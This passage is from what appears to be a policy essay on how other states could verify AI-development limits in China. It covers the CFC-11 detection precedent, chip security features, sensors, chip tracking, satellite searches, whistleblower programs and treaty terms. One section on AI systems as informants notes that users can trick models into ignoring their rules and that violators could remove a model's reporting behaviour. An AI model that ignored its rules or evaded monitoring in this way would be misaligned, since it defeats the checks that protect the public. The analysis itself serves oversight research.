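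New controls focused on carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11. Only sixteen Chinese companies produced it as a by-product, so they were far easier to monitor than thousands of foam makers. From June 2019, the ministry sent officials to all sixteen in two-week shifts and ordered the companies to install continuous monitors. Ten chemical manufacturers also set up a hotline and offered rewards of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, about $7,000 to $70,000, for reports of illegal production, sales or use. This resembles Szilard's scheme for rewarding informants, but it is much safer for the informants because they are reporting a company to their own government.

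The authorities never publicly accounted for most of the gas. China's 2019 report describes three illegal production sites, which held about 43 tonnes of finished CFC-11 in total. UNEP's technical experts estimated that unreported production had reached 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year. Stock on a single day is much smaller than a year's output, but EIA also judged, in *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone-killer gases*, that the sites found by then could not explain the total. In the prosecution, an employee of an insulation company that had used 850 tonnes over three years received a ten-month sentence.

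Chipperfield and colleagues calculate that global emissions still fell by 18,000 tonnes, or about a quarter, between 2018 and 2019, returning to their level before 2013. Emissions from eastern China in 2019 were 10,000 tonnes (±3,000) below their 2014–2017 average. Averaged over the globe, the ozone layer will return to its 1980 state only 0.4 to 1.3 years later than it would have without the rise in emissions. The stations that had detected the rise also measured the decline, so other governments did not have to rely on China's word for it.

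Foreign exposure was probably only part of the reason production fell. Shandong had been closing illegal plants since 2013, and the central government had tightened controls on carbon tetrachloride in January 2018, four months before Montzka and colleagues published. Eastern China's emissions of two related chemicals had also begun to fall, CFC-12 (which factories often make along with CFC-11) in about 2016 and carbon tetrachloride in about 2017. Production may therefore have been declining already when the scandal broke, although the nationwide inspections came afterwards.

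### How much depended on the wind

Air samples showed that there was a violation, roughly how large it was and when it ended, without help from anyone in China. This was possible partly because CFC-11 lasts for decades and spreads around the world. The ban was also complete, so outsiders didn't have to tell illegal production from legal production. South Korea and Japan lie downwind of China's industrial east, and both had stations with years of earlier measurements. If the factories had been in central Africa, they might have escaped notice for longer. Treaty members have since discussed a pilot project to find gaps in the network and sites for new stations, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations.

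Even with these advantages, detection was slow. UNEP's *CFC-11* puts the start of the undisclosed production at around 2007, about eleven years before the first public report. By comparison, the Soviet biological program stayed hidden for about fifteen years. Foam traps much of the gas for years, so air samples measure only what has escaped. In the early years, nobody could distinguish a modest new source from leaks in old foam. The 2007 date also depends on uncertain estimates of this leakage, so the true delay could be shorter.

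Unlike CFC-11 production, training an AI model releases no substance that a station in another country could collect and trace back to a forbidden computation. A data center has outward signs, such as its demand for electricity, but somebody has to look for them at or near the site.

The undercover part of the CFC-11 investigation might be easier to repeat. A company renting out undeclared chips would need customers, and an investigator could pose as one. This wouldn't work with a government that trained a prohibited model for its own use, because it would have no customers.

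## Limits on large-scale computing: what instruments and inspectors could check under any regime

A government that trained a prohibited model in secret would still need a building, a lot of electricity and many specialised chips, however strictly it censored the press. In March 2025 the largest machine listed in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 chips, needed about 300 megawatts and contained roughly $7 billion of hardware. By late 2026 the site with the largest power capacity known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers, was an Amazon campus in Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts. Few companies make the chips, and Nvidia makes most of them.

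The largest data centers are therefore more like missile silos than germ laboratories. They also take time to build, though less than two years from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But unlike a silo, which could hold only a missile, a data center can use the same chips to train a prohibited model one month and run a permitted chatbot the next, so telling which it is doing requires evidence from inside the building.

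*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assessed which AI agreements states could verify. It deliberately assumed difficult conditions, for example that developers can spread training over many small data centers at little cost, and that spies and soldiers will use AI for secret work. It concluded that states could not yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but could do so after about five years of serious effort, without speculative technology. Both sides would install simple monitoring hardware and share a data center for confidential checks. The report rated the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons much lower, as "very limited" now and "limited" later. The understanding between Trump and Xi about military decisions comes closest to that category.

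The plan for data centers doesn't require any engineer to talk to a foreigner. It does require a government to let the hardware in.

### Checking the work a state declares

Baker and colleagues propose that companies confidentially declare which large clusters of chips they own and what each one ran, including the finished model, the training data and the code. By "large" they mean thousands of AI chips working for months. The verifier would then look for evidence that doesn't depend on the companies' word.

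Some of the evidence could come from the chips themselves. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software. That software could log the chip's work and sign the log with a digital key that the owner cannot read. The signed log would certify that a given model came from given code and data. No other method gives such a direct view of what a chip has done. Nvidia, Huawei and other designers have built or announced related features, but these have often failed. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated a certified Intel security module, and a government could put far more effort into an attack. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's comparable technologies. Owners usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself, and replacing just four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The chip's designers would also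 have to disclose enough of the design to convince a rival that the chip had no back door.

Separate devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can design them for security alone and fit them to existing chips. One kind taps the cables between chips or servers and records a random sample of the traffic, which the verifier compares with what the declared work should have produced. The strongest version would tap every link, but manufacturers would first have to redesign the hardware around the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a conference paper, proposes monitoring traffic where the data center connects to the outside world. This would supply raw evidence for later checks but would not help find undeclared clusters.

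The other kind of device measures power, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Verifiers would combine these readings with a partial repeat of the declared work. They would pick random segments of a training run, run them again on chips that both sides guard, and see whether they got roughly the same result. A company might still fake a result that passes this test, and researchers have only partial defences against that. The sensors would show whether the declared work explains what the machines did:

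unexplained computing = capacity × time − declared work.

The error in this sum matters more as data centers grow. If verifiers can account for 95 percent of the computing a 100,000-chip data center could have done, the remaining 5 percent equals the work of 5,000 chips running the whole time, which is large by Baker and colleagues' definition. They accept that such methods suit agreements in which a small amount of undeclared computing would do little harm.

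Each government would also worry that the other had built its sensors for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, published designs, scan the devices, take apart a random sample and restrict what data can leave the building. INF Treaty negotiators faced a similar problem with the scanner at Votkinsk.

Proving which model a company trained doesn't show whether the model is allowed. If the rule bans a dangerous ability, someone has to test for it. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns to halt the race to superintelligence, calls such testing a difficult problem for now. It is equally difficult in California and Beijing. A cap on computing avoids the need for these tests, but it restricts harmless models along with dangerous ones.

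### Following the chips

None of these devices would help with a data center the verifier didn't know about. For that, Baker and colleagues suggest tracking chips from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors would pick random chips from a register and ask to see them. The leak formula also gives the chance that such a sample includes at least one missing chip. Suppose a state has a million registered chips and has secretly moved 10,000 to a hidden site. A random check of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of catching it. The formula assumes the checks are independent, which is safer here than it was for informants, because inspectors choose the sample, while a shared fear of the police can silence many informants at once. The chips would need identification marks that are hard to fake, so that the state could not substitute one for another, and inspectors would need access to any chip they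 chose.

The calculation covers only the chips on the register. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cites an estimate that Chinese companies may have smuggled in more than 100,000 AI chips in 2024, and these would be registered only if their owners declared them. China also makes its own chips. Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B by the end of March 2026, according to estimates used by Cottier and Bye (2026) in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. Tracking these would require inspectors at Chinese chip factories, and every year without inspectors adds to the number of chips that would have to be traced later.

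*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that methods tested on export controls could later serve an international agreement. It classes video inspections of data centers as relatively well established and intrusive only during setup. Audits of how much computing cloud companies supply to each customer would be new. It may be harder to persuade Beijing to accept these methods, because Washington would have developed them to keep China from getting chips.

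| Method | What it could prove | Readiness | What the state must allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which code and data produced a model | Early versions exist but are probably breakable | Disclosure of chip designs, random checks for tampering |
| Taps on links between chips | That the traffic fits the declared work | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Jointly vetted devices inside data centers |
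| Outside sensors and partial re-running | That results are genuine and little computing is unexplained | Can be fitted to existing chips, but technical problems remain | Sensors in data centers, confidential access to the work, a jointly guarded cluster |
| Tracking chips | That few registered chips have gone to hidden sites | Technically simple, but hard for chips already sold | Ownership records, inspectors at factories and data centers |

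A closed state could provide everything in the last column without allowing a free press or letting engineers emigrate. Some Chinese researchers are working on how it might do so. On November 24, 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It discusses how to turn broad goals into checkable claims, and divides the methods of checking them into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The researchers regard the three as complementary, and write that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need further testing and discussion with governments and industry. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary on a Tsinghua University website, Dong favours tamper-evident records and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about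 a model's data.

None of this commits the Chinese government, but it suggests that technical checks are easier to discuss in Beijing than the right of Chinese employees to inform on their employers. A closed state can go further and admit foreign inspectors, as the Soviet Union did under Gorbachev. A state might grant access more readily if its data centers contained few other secrets. Harack and colleagues' best practices include keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites, in line with Coe and Vaynman's theory.

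### Searching for data centers nobody declared

A state that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to expose it. Baker and colleagues conclude that a verification system is about as reliable as its weakest part, so better checks on declared data centers would not help much if hidden ones were easy to run. They treat satellite images and public information as supplements, because a determined state could probably evade either on its own.

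Satellites can still reveal a good deal. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse: extensive cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure their fans, then estimate the power available to the computers:

computer power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

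Dividing the estimated power by the power that each chip and its supporting equipment needs gives an estimate of the number of chips. For a Google building in Omaha, the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit implied. Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of that estimate, although equipment specifications suggest that the model could be wrong by a factor of two.

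Epoch AI warns that it may miss many data centers below 100 megawatts. Colossus needed about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so 100 megawatts would supply about 67,000 chips of that generation, while a cluster of 5,000 would need only about 7.5 megawatts. The smallest sites that Baker and colleagues would like to regulate are therefore far below the size that public satellite searches find reliably. Intelligence agencies have better satellites than Epoch AI, but smaller sites are still harder to tell from ordinary factories.

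Records held by utilities and suppliers could narrow the gap. Utilities know which customers use unusual amounts of electricity, and suppliers know who bought chips, cooling units and generators. In Iraq, foreign sales records exposed purchases that the government had hidden, and they would do the same for a state that bought its computing equipment abroad. Both kinds of record would be less useful against China, which makes much of this equipment itself and whose government owns the main grid companies. A treaty could give inspectors the right to see electricity and factory records, but they would have to check those records against other evidence, such as readings from their own meters. Harack and colleagues think that monitoring from outside can show the broad pattern of a state's investments in computing and power, but is of limited use for learning what the computers do.

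### What outsiders know about American and Chinese computing

Searches for data centers in the United States and China give a rough measure of how much openness helps. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a first release covering thirteen sites, all in the United States. By December 3, 2026, the database covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites are still American. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which reuses the data, counts only three Chinese sites among the 86 in an earlier version and attributes this to the limits of open sources.

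Epoch AI measures computing in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* put three Chinese sites at a combined total of about 182,000 in early November. Cottier and Bye think a fourth, in Ulanqab, probably matches or slightly exceeds their estimate of 81,000 for a Huawei campus. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to 2.8 million, so the four sites would account for roughly a tenth. That is well below the 46 percent worldwide, but secrecy doesn't explain the whole gap. The Chinese total includes chips rented abroad, the database may hold other Chinese sites, and China has more of its computing in data centers too small for Epoch AI to notice easily.

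The sources of this knowledge are clearer for individual sites. Epoch AI had six sources on the electrical capacity of OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, including direct reports and estimates from cooling equipment and chips. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building. The developer, Crusoe, had published both the site's power and its number of chips. A *New York Times* report alerted Epoch AI to Amazon's data centers in Mississippi. Local governments often post building and air-quality permits online, and one tax agreement in Texas gave details of another Crusoe site. These documents can describe a building before anyone has cleared the land, when satellite images would not yet show any construction.

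Estimating the computing power of Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, required more inference. Cottier and Bye bought satellite pictures of three zones of nearly identical buildings and left out one zone because it had too little cooling for many AI chips. In one picture, coloured "ghosts" around the fans showed that they were turning. Company documents described the type of server, but the researchers had to infer the number and mix of chips from estimates of Huawei's sales. They estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The top of that range is about four times the bottom, compared with about 1.4 times for Abilene. The Abilene range is for electricity rather than computing, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much less certain the Chinese estimate is.

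In November 2026 Epoch AI revised its estimate for another Huawei site, at Wuhu, from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000, while its power estimate changed only from 199 megawatts to 197. The analysts had estimated the power well enough from satellite images but had been wrong about which chips were using it, which a company statement or an inspector could have settled. Estimates for American data centers also contain large errors. A week earlier, Epoch AI had cut its projection for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million, and it still labeled its identification of the chips' owner as speculative.

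*Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that an older dataset covered 10 to 20 percent of computing performance in China and a similar share in the United States. This is weak evidence that the two countries were equally visible to outsiders. The Chinese share depends on one consultancy's national total, and it is hard to reconcile with the fact that the dataset contained only about 2 percent of the chips Nvidia had designed for sale in China. American companies could also be opaque, because a free press does not oblige private companies to publish their inventories. The dataset covered 43 percent of Meta's computing but none of Apple's.

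Some information about China's computing capacity is also public. China publishes a national total, which *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) puts at 788 exaflops in June 2025, equivalent to about 800,000 H100s, but the total doesn't show where the chips are. More usefully, Bloomberg reporters found plans for 39 data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in official investment documents, tenders and filings, according to 3DTested's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, say they have mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centers of all kinds, although published estimates of the country's capacity differed fifteenfold. Their firm sells the data, so it has a reason to emphasize its own coverage and the disagreement among other estimates. Still, some of China's apparent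 secrecy is probably due to foreigners not reading Chinese.

But the Chinese sources are easier to lose. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, announcements of Chinese supercomputers often led to American sanctions, and in 2022 China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, a public ranking of the world's fastest. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), the group hid the names of Chinese systems and rounded their figures in its GPU clusters dataset after reports that coverage by American think tanks had made China less open. It wanted to keep owners from deleting the public information behind the entries. An American company can also stop publishing, but it can't easily make a county remove its permits or a newspaper drop a story.

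### Limits that leave room for error

Other states could check whether China was complying with a limit on very large data centers without much help from Chinese society. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite pictures as an independent check on permits and company publications. The pictures would work for sites like Horinger even if those records disappeared. A treaty could forbid interference with satellites, as the ABM Treaty did, and let inspectors count the chips.

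A complete halt, like the total ban on CFC-11, would be easier to check than a partial one. If an agreement required a known site to stand idle, inspectors could watch its power supply and would not need to work out what the chips were computing. A rule that allowed some training and banned the rest would need the taps, sensors and shared computers, which would take several years to develop and require the state's continued consent.

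The difficulty of detecting hidden computing depends largely on how the treaty's limit compares with the number of untraced chips. Suppose a treaty bans only training runs that need 500,000 chips for three months, and tracking leaves at most 100,000 comparable chips unaccounted for. A state using all of them would need about fifteen months for the same run, and inspectors or intelligence agencies could discover it in that time. If the treaty instead banned runs that need 5,000 chips for three months, the same untraced chips could support twenty of them at once.

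The safe limit may also fall over time. Better chips and more efficient methods let developers do the same work with less hardware, so Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could permanently prevent violations involving a fixed amount of computing. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems while societies prepare defenses against what those systems can do. An agreement that began with giant data centers might have to cover smaller ones within a few years. Unless chip tracking had improved by then, the verifier would depend more on people who knew where the untraced chips were.

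## Whether AI workers in a closed state could report a violation

An engineer at a Chinese AI company who knew about chips in an unregistered building would have no safe way to tell a foreign government. The police or the company might be filming the office and running hidden software on the engineer's computer. Baker and colleagues point out that neither ordinary encryption nor networks such as Tor, which hide who is talking to whom, protect people in that position.

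One proposal, called personnel-based verification, relies on how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret. It has three layers. Employees can report violations through a whistleblower program, or they may reveal one by accident in interviews if their stories conflict. Intelligence agencies can also recruit sources and intercept messages. The intelligence layer doesn't need the suspected state's permission, but the other two work well only if that state cooperates.

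Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, instead class whistleblowers among the methods a government can use without the other side's approval. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a whistleblower program. Anyone can offer money and a phone number from abroad, but only the closed state can let its engineers talk in private without being monitored. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that a determined government might block employees from making contact, and suggest regular in-person conversations as a remedy.

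### Visits to a building the verifier controls

Under Baker and colleagues' plan, the verifier would secure a building near the company's offices, and the agreement would require the company to send relevant employees there periodically. Going there would not mark anyone as an informant, because colleagues would go too. All visits would last equally long, so nobody could tell who had a lot to say. In an open society, an engineer can meet a reporter in private and trust the reporter to protect a source's name. The building would replace the private meeting, and the equal visits some of the reporter's discretion.

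Equal visits protect an informant less well when the government can punish people without evidence. Suppose twenty people know about the diverted chips, and inspectors arrive at the right address a week after a round of visits. In a country with independent courts, the authorities would have twenty suspects and no evidence against any one of them, but a government that can detain all twenty could punish the informant without knowing who it was. The verifier could delay the inspection to protect the source, but the violation would continue in the meantime.

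Sending everyone would be impractical at the largest firms, such as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business, which each have about 100,000 employees. The company would send mainly the most relevant people, and it might leave out those who knew too much or send impostors in their place. Any visitor could expose the deception, and the verifier could also check names against publications and social media, test whether visitors knew what their jobs required, and assess whether the team was a plausible size.

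These checks work for a company the verifier knows about, but the verifier would have no list of staff for an entirely secret site. To find such a site, it would need to hear from people peripherally involved with it. Baker and colleagues list builders, maintenance and security staff, suppliers of chips and electricity, and employees in finance and procurement. A government that put a data center under water to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build underwater data centers, and that company's employees would then know about the site. Most of these people would have to contact the verifier themselves, because the routine visits would not reach them.

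### Checking a declaration without revealing secrets

Insiders may see a violation without realising it. An engineer may know that a cluster was busy all spring, but not that the company declared it idle. In an open society, journalists and independent experts can compare official claims with what workers tell them. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees make the comparison themselves, on a supervised computer.

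The company would load its declaration onto the computer, including its training code and a record of which projects used which chips. Employees would read the parts about their own work while a representative of each side watched from where neither could see the screen. The verifier's representative would check that the employee read the declaration, and the company's would make sure nobody copied it. The verifier would also take a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the files, to confirm that the company had made the same claims elsewhere. An employee could then report a discrepancy without handing over any code.

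The two sides would agree beforehand on what employees may disclose. Employees could describe the violation in general terms and hint at where to look, but they could not share copies of models, data or code. Whistleblower laws in open societies similarly distinguish protected reports from betrayals of secrets.

Companies would still worry that the verifier might use the visits for industrial espionage. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest agreeing on what the verifier may ask, so that a company could learn from its employees whether the verifier had pressed them for trade secrets. In a closed state, this safeguard would give the authorities a legitimate reason to question every employee after every visit, and anyone who had reported a violation would have to lie. Removing the safeguard would make the program safer for informants but harder for companies to accept.

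### Rewards, asylum and the terms of a draft treaty

Money is a proven incentive to report wrongdoing when the government wants to hear about it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. Wasil and colleagues describe three people who revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion of customer funds a day. The bank settled for $415 million, and the informants received $83 million.

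This arrangement pays for itself because the informant's own government collects the fine. If that government is the violator, the money has to come from abroad, and a large foreign payment would look like proof of spying. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, makes payments optional and warns that they might look like paying citizens to turn against their own countries. Baker and colleagues would limit payment to reports that someone could confirm independently, which would discourage fabricated reports like Curveball's.

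The draft treaty's main contribution is legal protection for employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers, along with relatives and close associates whom a disclosure puts at risk. Governments would have to prevent retaliatory dismissal, threats, imprisonment and restrictions on movement, and confidentiality agreements could not forbid reporting a violation. Mistreating a whistleblower would itself violate the treaty and could lead to sanctions. According to the treaty's commentary, the nuclear safeguards system has no such protection. But other countries would first have to learn of the mistreatment and show that it was retaliation, which would be difficult if a court had convicted the whistleblower of corruption.

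Offers of asylum are meant to make up for workers' lack of freedom to leave. Baker and colleagues mention asylum as an incentive, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes guaranteeing it to people who report violations. The draft treaty adds safe-conduct travel documents and secure transit, and extends the offer to families. It also cites two American precedents: a 1949 law that allowed up to a hundred defectors a year to settle in the United States with their immediate families, and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists. Both laws allowed people into the United States, but neither could get them out of the Soviet Union.

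Two other provisions of the draft treaty would make reporting less useful. The first allows a researcher's home government to oversee interviews so that it can prevent misconduct by the foreign interviewers. In Iraq, the presence of officials made scientists' denials almost worthless as evidence. The second requires the treaty's executive council to approve inspections of suspected sites by consensus, and the council's first members would be the United States and China. China could therefore block an inspection even if a Chinese engineer had risked prison to report the violation. The United States would learn something from the refusal, but an engineer might reasonably decide that this was not worth the risk.

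Baker and colleagues think it unclear whether any incentives could overcome a major effort by a state to divide up knowledge and keep its employees loyal, and they accept that everyone involved might lie. A state could also restrict the violation to a small group that it had vetted and kept under surveillance. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's newsletter *INSIDE AI #16*, Harack and colleagues reach a similar view in their Oxford report. They consider interviews useful mainly where the stakes are low, because states are unlikely to accept them in sensitive areas, and say that intimidation, loyalty and control of information limit whistleblower programs in national security.

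### What an engineer in China would risk

Chinese criminal law punishes anyone who illegally supplies state secrets or "intelligence" to foreigners, with up to life imprisonment in the most serious cases. A 2023 revision of the counter-espionage law also covers unclassified documents and data that bear on national security. The location of an undeclared cluster would easily fit that description. An AI agreement could require China to exempt reports to the verifier, but Chinese officials and courts would still decide which reports qualified.

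Leaving the country has also become harder. Since September 15, 2026, China has been able to stop people from leaving if it suspects them of endangering its industry or technology by breaching controls on exports or technology trade, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). The News International's *China tightens exit restrictions for citizens to safeguard national technology security* (2026) reported that authorities can also impose travel bans for misconduct abroad. An engineer who spoke to a verifier at a foreign conference and then went home might not be able to leave again.

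Some AI specialists faced travel limits before these rules. *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that leading specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need approval to travel abroad, and that the government recently extended this requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives. China had long restricted the movements of nuclear scientists, university researchers and staff of state-owned companies, and now treats AI specialists in the private sector in much the same way.

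The reported motive for the travel limits is to keep technology and skilled people from going to foreign competitors, not to hide treaty violations. But the limits would still make it harder to report one, because an engineer whose family cannot travel without permission would have to leave them behind to seek asylum abroad. MIRI's ban on retaliation might not help, because a travel rule that applies to every leading engineer isn't retaliation against any of them. An agreement would have to address general travel limits explicitly, perhaps by guaranteeing that engineers and their families could travel together.

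The Chinese state does encourage reports that serve its own purposes. Its safety regulators pay workers who report dangerous conditions, and its security ministry rewards tips about suspected spies. Chemical manufacturers offered similar rewards after the CFC-11 scandal. Whether this practice would help an AI agreement depends on who is breaking it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, distinguishes secret government projects from established companies and from rogue researchers with few resources. If Beijing wanted to keep the agreement, it could probably catch a disobedient company or professor at least as well as an open country could, because its police face fewer legal limits on searches and surveillance. But if the government itself were breaking the agreement, workers who reported to a ministry would be reporting to the government responsible for the violation.

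### An anonymous account from Huawei

Some information about Chinese AI companies gets out anyway. In 2025 a group called HonestAGI published an analysis of Pangu Pro MoE, a model Huawei had recently released for download. The group found a correlation of 0.927 between the model's parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and those of a model from Alibaba's Qwen series. Similar models usually score no higher than 0.7, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, so the result suggested that Huawei had not trained its model independently. Huawei acknowledged referring to open-source work, which it described as common practice.

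An anonymous writer who claimed to work at Huawei then made a more serious accusation on GitHub, an American website for sharing code. The writer alleged that a team called the Small Model Lab had repeatedly presented competitors' trained models as its own, first Qwen and then DeepSeek-V3. The writer had heard from colleagues that the team even trained on bad data to remove traces of Qwen. Another team had meanwhile struggled to train large models from scratch on Huawei's own chips, and the writer resented the unequal treatment.

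If the account is true, it exposed the kind of false claim about a model's origin that an AI verifier would want to know about. It also shows that a detailed technical accusation can get out of China without anyone visiting a secure building. Outsiders could partly check the accusation because anyone could download the two models and compare them, which they couldn't do with a model that a government trained in secret.

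The account accused Huawei of copying a domestic rival, which embarrassed the company without obviously harming the state. The foam makers who talked about CFC-11 were in a similar position. Neither case is much evidence of what engineers would do if the secret belonged to the army. The writer also posted online instead of using an official channel, and did so anonymously, so readers could not confirm that the account came from an employee.

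### How many people would have to keep quiet

Suppose 1,000 people know about a violation. At the rough Soviet rate of one decisive disclosure per 450,000 person-years, the chance that any of them reveals it within a year is about 0.2 percent. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of revealing it that year, disclosure is nearly certain. Visits, rewards and asylum are meant to move a closed state towards the higher rate. To reach even a 50 percent chance of disclosure within the year, they would have to make each insider about 300 times as likely to talk as in the Soviet program, and about 1,300 times as likely for a 95 percent chance.

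Companies publish lists of contributors with their models, and these lists give a rough idea of how many insiders there might be. Baker and colleagues counted the names for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini, and the commentary to the draft treaty gives numbers for newer models. The table applies the leak formula to each team. The last column shows the result if automation replaced nine-tenths of the people.

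| Model | Listed contributors | Chance of disclosure in a year at the Soviet rate | At 1% per person | At 1% per person, with a tenth of the staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 287 | 0.06% | 94% | 25% |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 529 | 0.12% | 99.5% | 41% |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 1,254 | 0.28% | over 99.9% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 470 | 0.10% | 99% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 199 | 0.04% | 86% | 18% |
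| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 177 | 0.04% | 83% | 16% |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 168 | 0.04% | 82% | 16% |

The companies counted contributors differently, so Gemini's team was not necessarily four times the size of GPT-4's. OpenAI's list for GPT-4 leaves out Microsoft staff, although Microsoft supplied the computers. The number of "core" contributors varies even more, from 85 for GPT-4 to 222 for Llama 3 and 712 for Gemini. All the lists probably omit people who could report some violations, such as the builders of data centers. But a secret project would tell as few people as possible what they were working on. The three Chinese teams in the table are already smaller than the others, although this may partly reflect how the companies give credit.

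Automation could shrink these numbers quickly. AI companies are working to automate their engineers' work, and Scher expects that AI systems will probably do much of the research, and perhaps all of it, by the time governments sign an agreement. Baker and colleagues reply that some people would remain, including managers, the staff who build and maintain data centers, and anyone overseeing the AI systems. But a technician who replaces broken chips may not know what the chips are computing. The people who did know would mostly be senior managers and officials, whom a government can choose for their loyalty.

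### AI systems as informants

If AI systems replace human engineers, they might also take over the engineers' role as potential whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require developers to train all automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a milder version, in which countries agree that their models will not help anyone break international treaties. A verifier could repeat part of a model's training to check that the developer had included this rule.

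The obvious weakness is that the violator controls the model and could remove the behaviour, or never train it into the copy used for secret work. Baker and colleagues answer that this would at least create new human insiders, who might talk. But there may be few of them. If five people could do the job, and each had a 1 percent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of a disclosure would be about 5 percent.

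Even an unaltered model would have trouble making a report. It cannot go to the verifier in person, and a government running it in a sealed data center can read and delete its messages. Users can also trick current models into ignoring their rules. *Mechanisms to Verify* estimates that current models could become resistant to such tricks within a few years, but says that giving far more capable systems the right values might be extremely hard. It estimates that the whole approach would take anywhere from one year to a hundred, and puts a question mark next to that range.

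Running more copies of a model would not make a report much more likely either. In the leak formula, a thousand copies are closer to one insider than to a thousand, because they will tend to behave alike, while a thousand engineers have different consciences and different reasons to be afraid. If the government finds a way to keep one copy quiet, the same method will probably work on the rest.

### When the agreement limits research

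MIRI wants to restrict some AI research as well as large-scale computing, because better methods would gradually defeat a limit on computing alone. The draft treaty cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 of the same chips in five years. A verifier who could find a cluster of 100,000 chips might well miss one of 400.

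Secret research is much harder to detect than secret training. Scher cites a study which found that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. The draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites, so that half could have been developed on equipment the treaty leaves unmonitored. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

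Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on research, and expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective against secret projects. Scher thinks that a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI, which is a manageable number to watch, at least for now. The draft treaty would have officials keep track of where these people work, a job that Rotblat wanted to give to their fellow scientists. A closed state could easily supply employment records, but a verifier would need independent evidence that they were true.

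Making the research illegal would also discourage it. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The guess is least convincing for a secret government project, whose staff would have official permission to break the law. Scher suggests that leaders publicly declare such work a serious offence even when a superior orders it. An American precedent dates from 1973, when the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's legal charter. Szilard had doubted that a similar appeal would work in Moscow.

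Instruments could still help when researchers tried to use what they had learned. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a secret team might need a big cluster to test its results or train a useful model. If inspectors monitored the big clusters, they could check the code for methods that nobody had published before the agreement. Scher considers this review especially valuable because it would work without anyone confessing to the earlier research. It would fail if the state also had a large hidden data center. Once AI systems could do the research themselves, a secret project would need only computing power, and the verifier would again have to search for chips.

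## AI insiders and the press in the United States and Europe

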